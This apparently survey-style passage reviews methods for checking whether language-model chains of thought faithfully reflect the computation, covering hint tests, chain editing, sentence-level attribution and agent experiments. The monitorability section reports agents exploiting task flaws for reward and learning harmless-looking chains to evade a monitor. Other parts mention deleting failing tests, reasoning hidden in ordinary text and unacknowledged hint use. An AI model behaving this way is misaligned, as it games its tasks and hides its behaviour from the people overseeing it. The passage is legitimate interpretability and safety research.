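| LIME, SHAP and other attribution by altered inputs | answer or single action | replay | intervenes |
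| changing the question or the written reasoning | chain | replay | intervenes |
| resampling from a point in the reasoning | chain | replay | observes, or intervenes if the text is changed first |
| probes | answer or chain | activations | observes |
| activation patching | answer or chain | activations | intervenes |
| failure attribution from a log | trajectory | text | observes |
| provenance graphs | trajectory or system | text | observes |
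| replay with a changed step | trajectory | replay | intervenes |
| comparing rubric labels across many logs | system | text | observes |
| removing tools, as in AgentSHAP | system | replay | intervenes |

Gradient-based attribution methods measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, but they need the network's weights, so they belong with the activation methods. "Observational" has a different meaning in *Opening the Black Box*, which applies the word to most research on reasoning circuits, although several of the studies it describes altered activations. It criticizes researchers for explaining a mechanism without going on to use it to control or correct the model.

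The methods would show different things about the airline run. Reading the log would reveal the misread fee. Replaying the run with the correct fee, using a simulated booking tool instead of the real one, would test whether the mistake led to the booking. A probe could test whether the model's activations still represented the right ticket type when it wrote the wrong fee. If they did, the model had the information but failed to use it, so a clearer fare page might not help.

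Researchers diagnose failures far more often by reading the agent's log than by rerunning the agent. Wang and colleagues compare sixteen studies of failure diagnosis and list only three as locating the fault mainly by executing or intervening. The others mostly search the log, learn from labelled examples or draw on past diagnoses. None of the sixteen gives its main result while the agent is still running.

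Researchers have rarely applied activation-based methods to whole trajectories. Raza and colleagues list activation patching among the methods for a full trajectory, but a patch changes the computation in particular passes of the network. A long run contains many thousands of passes, and researchers still have to work out which ones matter.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

The surveys classify chains of thought differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues class a chain of thought as a local explanation, but warn that it may be unfaithful. *Opening the Black Box* concludes that a chain of thought often fails to reflect how the model decided, and rejects the idea that having one amounts to explainability. Raza and colleagues include chains of thought among the ways to explain an agent's plans, but want them checked against logs or internal evidence when faithfulness matters most. Wang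 and colleagues treat written reasoning as one kind of information that a log may contain.

The surveys disagree partly about what "explanation" means, specifically whether an explanation only has to be plausible or must also be faithful. This question accounts for most of the difference between Atakishiyev and colleagues and *Opening the Black Box*.

*Opening the Black Box* argues that a chain of thought can capture at most one of the network's routes to an answer, because the network uses several in parallel while the chain presents a single line of steps. Experiments support the claim that the routes run in parallel, but the conclusion goes too far, because a text can mention several considerations one after another. Leaving some out is also different from misreporting them.

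The survey gives mixed evidence on whether a model's written steps explain its reasoning. It describes attention heads, small components of the network, that read the last written step to produce the next one. In such cases the model uses its text as working memory. But the survey also cites experiments in which models solved complex problems after writing rows of dots instead of reasoning steps. The extra computation helped the models, although the dots did not explain how they reached their answers.

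Researchers use several tests to measure whether a particular chain of reasoning is faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists three from earlier work: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and rephrasing it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes another, which involves changing a factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Each test changes something different, so a chain could pass one and fail another. None of the six surveys is devoted to comparing such tests.

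### Where the evidence is thin

Raza and colleagues identify tool use, memory and multi-agent systems as the main gaps in interpretability. For explanations aimed at users, they add the gaps of how to communicate uncertainty and how to attribute results among several agents.

The last of these seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who list all sixteen of their failure-diagnosis studies as applicable to multi-agent systems. Timing explains some of the difference, because the search by Raza and colleagues ended with 2025 and most of the sixteen studies are dated 2026. Finding the agent at fault is also a narrower task than explaining how agents work together. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty program because the orchestrator left a requirement out of its instructions. A method that identifies the coder as the agent at fault finds where the fault appeared, and may be scored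 as correct, but misses the message that caused it.

That message can be recovered only if it was recorded along with its sender and recipient. Wang and colleagues find that logs usually cover each agent's own activity well but record the connections between agents much less consistently. Logs also include reasoning and permissions less often than inputs and outputs. When the reasoning is missing, a method called Watson reconstructs a likely version from the agent's inputs and outputs. This reconstruction may help a developer, but it is an inference and not a record of the agent's own chain of thought.

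*XAgen* (2025) presents a tool for correcting multi-agent workflows and calls explaining such systems an open challenge. It adds that most tools for monitoring agents serve developers, although designers, product managers and subject experts also have to find and correct mistakes and may need a different kind of explanation.

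## Does the written reasoning show what the model computed?

In the invented airline run, the log alone isn't enough to confirm that the sum in step 5 is the reason for the €70 quote, though a reader will naturally assume it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is not enough on its own to explain a model's output, and that anyone who uses it as an explanation has to verify it by other means. Other researchers dispute how much the usual tests prove, and how much a chain has to disclose to be useful.

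### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four conditions. Their running example is finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm for the longest side, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

Each step in an explanation must be causally relevant, meaning that it influences the answer. For a question x, a chain r and an answer y, the test compares p(y | x, r) with p(y | x, r′), where r′ is the chain with one step altered. Suppose someone changes the line about the longest side to say that the length isn't 13 cm. If the model still answers 30, the line had no influence on the answer and doesn't belong in the explanation.

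Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the line. The written reasoning still looks like a calculation, although the result came from the prompt.

A complete chain of thought discloses every factor that was critical to the answer and how those factors fit together, though it need not list every internal operation. Barez and colleagues cite a study that traced activations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. The example doesn't quite fit, because the model wrote that description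 after answering, so it was not a chain of thought.

Soundness means that the steps follow accepted standards of reasoning, such as logic. In one kind of failure, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the correct perimeter, 30 cm. Someone following the written steps would get 33 cm, so the model must have corrected the mistake in a way that the steps don't mention.

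Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about soundness. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they also call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. Soundness is better kept separate from faithfulness because a faithful account may have to include a mistake, as with the airline agent's €20 note.

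### Planting a hint

The most common test adds something to the prompt that will influence the answer and checks whether the chain mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

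The acknowledgment rate is the number of cases that pass step 4 divided by the number kept in step 3. It mainly tests whether the chains are complete, and a low rate is evidence that they aren't. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate doesn't establish that the rest of the chain affected the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the ordering.

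Those models did not have the training that produces long chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, tested two models that did, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It added six types of hint to questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%.

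The study also found that rewarding models for correct results modestly raised the rate at which they mentioned hints, but the rate then levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025) nevertheless found that reasoning training increased how often models mentioned hints. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model from the same company.

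### Twelve newer models

A much larger test followed in March 2026. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA to twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

Claude Sonnet 4 read the chains in which a model had switched to the hinted option and judged whether each one relied on the hint, not just whether it mentioned it. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

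DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. So the increase isn't evidence that reasoning models in general have become more faithful.

Young concludes that training and model family predict the rate better than size does. Across the twelve models, the number of weights used for each token accounted for only 7% of the variation. But twelve models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training. In the OLMo family, from the research institute AI2, a model with 32 billion weights scored 81.0% and one with 7 billion scored 56.9%. Two models of similar size from Alibaba's Qwen family were 12 points apart. Barez and colleagues cite one earlier study in which larger models gave less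 faithful explanations and another in which they gave more faithful ones.

### What counts as an acknowledgment

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), used three classifiers to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in each of the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases. The second, a pipeline, accepted every match from that search and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three LLM judges, which decided by majority vote. It found acknowledgments in 82.6% of cases. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, found them in 69.7%.

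The overall figures conceal larger disagreements about particular hints:

| What the hint tells the model | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| tags around the question give this option as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
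| the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, the pipeline found an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 found none, and the reverse happened twice. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06.

A typical disputed chain mentions that the professor suggested option B, then gives a careful analysis that also arrives at B. A text pattern matches the mention of the professor, but the judge rejects the case because the chain presents the analysis, rather than the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. This verdict makes sense only because the experiment has already established that the answer changed when the hint appeared. Without that information, the chain would read like an account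 of someone hearing an opinion and confirming it independently.

The choice of classifier can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models with the pipeline and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while the larger OLMo model went from ninth to third. Young therefore advises researchers to report the range of results from at least two classifiers and to avoid comparing rates across studies that used different ones. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so his data can't show which classifier would agree most with a careful human reader.

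### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint giving a professor's opinion might lead a model to work through option B first, and an argument it finds there might decide the answer. A chain containing only that argument would be incomplete, because it omits why the model started with B, but it would correctly report what decided the answer.

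Barez and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk. That doesn't really answer the objection, which is about how much of the measured rate is actually unfaithfulness. They distinguish more carefully in their own table of failures, where they describe a chain that gives reasons for a planted answer as actively misleading, but a chain that omits an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false".

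Young's counts suggest that hint tests can also exaggerate how often models fail to acknowledge a hint's influence, because a model may switch to the hinted option by chance. His sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%), compared with 650 of 5,976 (11%) for the hint about an earlier conversation, which had the lowest acknowledgment rate. If chance alone causes switches at about the 3% rate, more than a quarter of those 650 switches may not reflect the hint's influence. Excluding them could raise that hint's acknowledgment rate from 36% to as much as 50%. This estimate is rough, because reordering the options may affect a model in other ways. Repeating each question several times without a hint would provide a proper baseline.

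A reasoning model also writes two texts, the chain and the answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for words related to the hint in each, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| chain and answer | 32.4% |
| chain only | 55.4% |
| answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its chains of thought contained such words 93% of the time, but its answers never did. Someone who reads only the answers will therefore miss most of the references to the hints.

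The word lists are crude, however. They include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in several thousand words of ordinary reasoning. The answers are much shorter, and the prompt only asked the model to select one option, yet a bare letter counts as an omission. Young writes in *Lie to Me* that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment, but the data don't show whether the models suppressed anything or just gave short answers, as instructed.

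### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Hint tests change the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the chain instead, which tests causal relevance more directly. They intervened in several ways:

- **Truncation.** The researcher cuts the chain off after some of its steps and has the model answer at once. If a tenth of the chain already leads to the same answer as the whole, the other nine tenths probably didn't decide it.
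- **Corruption.** The researcher inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there. If the model was using that step, the mistake should carry through to the answer, unless the model notices and corrects it.
- **Paraphrase.** The researcher rewrites the chain in different words with the same meaning. If the answer changes, something in the exact wording influenced it that a reader would not have seen.

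An unchanged answer is a warning sign when a reasoning step has been corrupted, but it is reassuring when the step has been paraphrased, because it suggests that the answer doesn't depend on content hidden in the wording. Roger and Greenblatt have shown that a model can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. Barez and colleagues group deleted and paraphrased steps together and treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness in both cases, which is wrong for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

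Lanham and colleagues found that how much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied considerably from task to task. Altering the chain changed the answer on some tasks but not on others. A single faithfulness score for a model therefore averages over tasks with very different levels of dependence.

The tests can err in both directions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a chain of thought for √144 from which someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12". The model still answers 12, but it may well have used the line when it was there. Networks often have several routes to the same result, and when one is blocked, another can take over, so the test can miss a real cause.

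Editing a chain of thought can also produce text that the model would almost never write. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the unusual text rather than the missing step. Barez and colleagues call separating these two explanations an open problem. Resampling, in which the model writes its own alternative to a step, partly addresses it.

### When the model needs its chain

A model can probably recall that √144 is 12. To multiply two six-digit numbers, it usually has to write down partial products and read them back, because it can't do all the work in a single pass of the network. The partial products are then part of the computation, so changing one should change the final product.

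For √144, the model has effectively settled on the answer before it writes its chain of thought, so the chain has the same causal role as a justification written afterwards. The chain may be correct and even helpful, but the model could have written something else and still given the same answer.

The main defence of chains of thought relies on this distinction. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that if bad behaviour takes real planning, the model has to do that planning in the text. A monitor, which is a person or program that reads the chain to detect bad behaviour, can then see it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument in August 2025. Young summarises METR's position as the view that a chain can be informative even when it is not faithful.

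Following a hint in a multiple-choice question takes almost no planning, because the model only has to pick the letter it was given. The model barely needs its chain of thought in these tests, so a low rate of acknowledging the hint is weak evidence about long tasks in which the model depends on its written reasoning.

Monitoring a model through its chain of thought requires what researchers call monitorability, which means that someone reading the chain can detect the behaviour they are looking for. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a coding agent's chain may misdescribe how the model found a bug and still contain a plan to delete the failing test. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that chains revealed when agents in training were exploiting flaws in their tasks to collect rewards. But monitorability can disappear if developers train against the monitor. When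 the training also rewarded chains that looked harmless to the monitor, the agents learned to write such chains and continued cheating.

The defence has another weakness, because a model may depend on the text without depending on its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on random or corrupted intermediate steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Extra tokens give the network more computation whatever their content, as with the rows of dots mentioned earlier. Truncation alone can't show whether a model uses the content or only the extra computation, because it removes both. Corruption is more informative because it keeps the text about the same length.

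Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought can be part of the computation on hard tasks, and they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task. They also accept that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine. The justification would at least help a doctor check the diagnosis, but the doctor wouldn't know that the model relies on resemblance, which could cause mistakes with unusual patients.

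Some people find this standard too strict because humans also explain their decisions badly. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, that training can make a model's text diverge from its computation, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The last two points explain why checking models is both necessary and possible, but they don't establish how faithful a chain of thought must be for a given use.

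### Comparing what a chain presents with what the model uses

Hint and editing tests usually focus on the final answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares two kinds of dependence between steps throughout the chain. A step depends semantically on the earlier steps it logically follows from, and predictively on the earlier steps that affect the probability that the model writes it.

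Let q be the question and A₁, …, Aₙ the steps. For each step, σ(Aᵢ) is a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough, together with the question, to derive Aᵢ. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that the earlier steps provide about Aᵢ has two parts:

I(Aᵢ; A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁ | q) = I(Aᵢ; σ(Aᵢ) | q) + I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ))

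The first term on the right covers the steps the chain presents as support. The second covers any further influence from steps that shouldn't matter. Summing the first term over all the steps and the answer gives the faithful total, D₂, and summing the second the same way gives the unfaithful total, D₁. The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

Suppose a chain contains a fee of €20, a remark that the customer is travelling to a wedding, a fare difference of €50 and then a calculated total of €70. The total follows from the two amounts. If the wedding remark also makes the model more likely to write €70, that influence counts towards D₁.

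Liu and colleagues report that the measure responded as intended when they deliberately introduced hidden dependence. On mathematics and on questions that require several facts, models were less certain of answers that depended more on unstated support. This dependence had a weak or inconsistent connection with correctness, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the chain of thought was faithful. They also fine-tuned models to reduce the share of unstated support and report no loss of accuracy.

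Every term in the formula is conditional on the question, so a hint in the question that affects the answer without passing through any written step would not show up in D₁. Hint tests can detect this kind of hidden influence from the prompt, whereas the measure detects hidden connections between steps, so a chain can do well on one and badly on the other.

### How often researchers rely on chains

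To find out whether researchers take these problems into account, Barez and colleagues searched an online archive for papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought. They collected the 1,000 most recent, which dated from April 2024 to June 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument that relies on the chain of thought.

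GPT-4o placed 217 papers, or 21.7%, in the top two levels, where a central method or safety claim depends on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. In 186 of these, the method depended on this, for example by diagnosing a model's errors from its chains. The other 31 relied on chains for safety or deployment. Another 152 papers presented chains to readers as explanations but did not otherwise rely on them. The share in the top two levels was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13).

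The true share may be well below the headline figure of 21.7%, although GPT-4o may also have missed some papers. As a check, a human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed to within one level on 80% of them, but the annotator rejected ten papers that GPT-4o had placed in the top two levels. If GPT-4o placed about the same share of the sample in those levels as it did of the whole set, the annotator rejected ten out of roughly 22. Most of the ten used chains in their methods, for instance as a training signal, without making any claim about interpretability.

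The count also depends on the definition. In an earlier version of the paper, Barez and colleagues used a simpler classification and counted 244 papers. In that version, 63% of the papers on autonomous systems relied on chains of thought, compared with 38% in the newer version.

The top level also includes papers that use chains for monitoring. Barez and colleagues say the claims in the top two levels would fail if chains were unfaithful, but monitoring only requires a chain to contain enough evidence of the behaviour in question. Incomplete chains may therefore be good enough for some of those 31 papers.

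### What agents say, believe and do

An agent writes its reasoning before it acts, and researchers can compare that reasoning with the consequences of the action. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons in Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and shared cards appear in stages. Language-model agents played against one another and against simple programs with fixed strategies.

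Their system, also called TriEx, records three kinds of evidence at every decision:

- Before acting, the agent writes a short rationale and fills in a form with its intended action, its view of the situation and the evidence for it.
- The agent keeps a numerical profile of each opponent, with traits such as aggressiveness and willingness to take risks, and updates it as the game goes on.
- A rule-based program and an LLM judge compare the agent's account with its action and with calculated facts, such as its chance of winning the hand.

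An explanation counts as faithful if it agrees with the action and the calculated facts, and as rationalised if it contradicts them or leaves out beliefs that mattered. Most explanations were faithful before any shared cards appeared. The share of rationalised explanations rose sharply once shared cards appeared, and stayed near that level for the rest of the hand. Wang and colleagues interpret this as explanations becoming less faithful as decisions become more complex.

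Their definition doesn't quite support that interpretation. If an agent overestimates its hand, states that estimate and bets accordingly, it has given a true account of its decision, but the account may count as rationalised because it contradicts the calculated odds. Wang and colleagues also report that the LLM judges agreed less with the rule-based program after the shared cards appeared, so part of the apparent decline could come from less reliable judging in those stages.

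The test of beliefs is stronger because it uses an intervention. Wang and colleagues raised or lowered one trait in an opponent's profile, kept everything else the same, and reran the decision 50 times for each model and direction. Changing aggressiveness altered the action in 26% of cases, and changing willingness to take risks did so in 27%. The changes went in the expected direction nearly 90% of the time. They also reran decisions with the original profile and concluded that chance could not explain the pattern.

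The agents used their recorded beliefs at least some of the time. These beliefs are numbers that the system stores and gives back to the model before each decision. The experiment shows that the model responds to the profile it receives, but the profile may not capture everything the model has inferred about an opponent.

The judges were much better at some questions than others. Their scores for the faithfulness of explanations correlated only moderately with the rule-based program's scores (0.29 to 0.39). But when they judged whether an agent overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait, they were right 94.8% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the judge. Wang and colleagues recommend trusting categories and rankings over absolute scores. Young's results fit this advice only partly, because his classifiers gave yes-or-no verdicts and still ranked the models differently. Verdicts about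 poker can also be checked against calculated facts, which most written reasoning does not provide.

### Changing a step in an agent's reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the chain-editing test to agents. It treats a run as a structural causal model, a description of which variables influence which others, so that a researcher can set one variable and observe what follows. The procedure has four parts:

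1. Run the agent and record its reasoning steps and its final answer a.
2. Replace one step, sₖ, with an altered version.
3. Let the agent continue from there to a new answer a*.
4. Measure the similarity in meaning, S(a, a*), and derive a score φ, which is low when the answers are similar.

A low φ indicates that the agent's answer didn't depend on the step, which the framework calls causal decoupling. In the airline run, a researcher could change the note in step 3 from €20 to €120. If the agent still booked the flight and told the customer the same thing as before, the written calculation had little effect on its decision.

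*Project Ariadne* treats high similarity as proof that the step had a negligible effect, but the agent can reach the same answer in other ways. It might reopen the fare page, notice that the altered note doesn't match and correct it. The original note would still have been a cause in the original run. Low similarity is not conclusive either, since two runs can diverge by chance.

Comparing final answers also misses much of what an agent does. Two runs could end with the same message, that the flight has moved to Sunday at a cost of €70, when one run charged €170 and the other charged nothing because the booking had failed. A test for agents would have to compare the tool calls and the state of the database as well as the text.

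## Which steps of a reasoning chain determine the answer?

A test of a whole chain of thought can show that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not which part it depends on. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential sentences, which they call thought anchors. They measured influence in several ways, and the results differ because a sentence can change the direction of the reasoning or supply a number that the model was always going to calculate and then use.

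### Sentences as the unit

Methods that trace a single pass of the network explain one token at a time, which is too fine a scale for a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens. Paragraphs are too coarse, since one paragraph may contain a plan, a calculation and a doubt, which a single score can't separate. Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as a compromise. Sentences are more coherent than tokens, and they often match the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide up a chain. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also treats the sentence as the basic unit of reasoning.

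GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by function. The most common was active computation (33%), followed by fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (16%) and uncertainty management (14%). Uncertainty management includes backtracking, where the reasoning model writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake" and returns to an earlier point.

### Forcing an early answer

The simplest method is to repeat the previous section's truncation at every sentence. Bogdan and colleagues cut the chain off at each point, add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and record 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the difference between the distributions of answers just before and just after it. Calculations had the highest scores.

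This method tends to miss plans. Suppose a plan in sentence 10 leads a model to do a calculation in sentence 60, and the model can't answer correctly until it has done that calculation. The forced answers will be wrong both just before and just after sentence 10, so the plan scores zero.

### Resampling from a sentence

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence S, the procedure is:

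1. Keep the chain up to the point just before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each time, it writes its own replacement for S, then the rest of the chain and an answer.
2. Keep the chain up to and including S, and let the model continue 100 times from there.
3. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

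D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. P is the distribution without the original sentence, and Q is the distribution with it. The result is zero if the two are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer 90 times in 100 with the sentence and 40 times in 100 without it. Counting all wrong answers as one, the divergence is

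0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ −0.324 + 1.075 ≈ 0.75 nats

The divergence is never negative, so readers can't tell from a high score whether a sentence helped. A harmful sentence that lowered the success rate from 90% to 40% would score 0.55 nats.

In step 1, the model often replaces S with a sentence that means the same thing. Such a replacement gives little evidence about what would have happened without the idea, so Bogdan and colleagues keep only replacements with a different meaning. They convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A replacement counts as different if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is below 0.8, the median in their data. They call the filtered score counterfactual importance and the unfiltered one resampling importance.

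The filter can change the divergence a lot. Suppose half the replacements merely reword S and lead to the correct answer 90% of the time, while the other half say something else and lead to it 40% of the time. Without the filter, the success rate is 65% and the divergence is 0.23 nats. The filter removes the rewordings, which lowers the success rate to 40% and raises the divergence to 0.75 nats.

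### Planning and backtracking

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose 10 that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, giving 20 chains that averaged 144 sentences. They left out the sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

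Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. Forced answers suggest the reverse for calculations. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that high-level sentences organise and steer the reasoning. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment on the same problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another DeepSeek model.

Resampling can also measure the effect of a sentence S on a later sentence. The score is the probability that the later sentence appears, in the same or similar words, when S is present, minus its probability when the model has replaced S with something different. In one chain, the model compared how many 4s and 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability that the model would announce a step-by-step check by 32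 percentage points. Despite the check, the chain ended in a wrong answer.

The 10 problems are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning. The model's success on them was also uncertain, so a sentence could change the outcome. No sentence can score highly on a problem that the model always solves.

### Receiver heads and attention suppression

The other two methods need access to the network's attention heads, each of which controls how strongly one position in the text draws on earlier ones. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the paper calls receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. The paper identifies these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high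 when a few values are far larger than the rest.

Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same scoring to a smaller, 7-billion-weight model from the same DeepSeek series and also found that many of the highest-scoring sentences were plans or reflections. But a sentence's position also affects its score. A later sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow it.

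Attention doesn't prove influence, so Bogdan and colleagues disabled heads and measured the model's accuracy on 32 problems. Accuracy was normally 64%. It fell to 28% when they disabled 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, and to 37% when they disabled 512 other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. Receiver heads seem to matter more than average, but the difference only became clear when the researchers disabled more than a quarter of the model's heads.

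A more direct test, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how much the token probabilities change in each later sentence. This is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The drawback is that the network has to process text with one sentence hidden, which it never did in training.

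These methods agree only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.20 between attention suppression and resampling, 0.22 between receiver-head scores and resampling, and 0.19 between receiver-head scores and attention suppression. The correlations were positive in nearly all the chains, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlation between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. That is fair, but at a correlation of 0.2, a sentence's rank under one method is still a poor predictor of its rank under another. Developers who each used a different method could get quite different lists of important sentences.

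### From 20 bits to 19

One problem asks how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model starts out towards the wrong answer, calculating 20 bits in sentence 8 and repeating the figure as a conclusion in sentence 11. Resampling shows that the chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggests calculating the number's decimal value instead. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. Forcing the model to answer immediately after it doesn't reveal this importance, because the model still has to do the conversion before it can give the right answer.

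Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements that the model wrote for sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer and two led to the right answer. Of those two, one also proposed converting to decimal, and the other proposed converting the number step by step.

In sentence 32 the model calculates the decimal value, 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so in sentence 41 the model gives the number's length as 19 bits. That conflicts with its earlier answer, so it repeats the conversion and in sentence 66 gives leading zeros as a possible explanation. Suppressing attention to the doubt in sentence 12 affected sentence 43, which states the new result, and sentence 66, which tries to explain the difference, although both come much later.

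A calculation can also be necessary and still score low, as one in this chain does. The model needs the number 419,430, but once it has decided in sentence 13 to convert to decimal, it will almost always calculate that number. Removing sentence 32, which contains the number, just makes the model recalculate it. Resampling therefore attributes the importance to the decision in sentence 13. Corrupting the number in sentence 32 would test whether the model uses it.

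*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises attention suppression for measuring how the probabilities of all possible tokens change at a later position, rather than the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote there. It also criticises the method for blocking only one sentence at a time. In this chain, the 20-bit figure appears in both sentence 8 and sentence 11, so blocking either one leaves the other available. The paper proposes AttriCoT, a method that can combine the results of many different removals.

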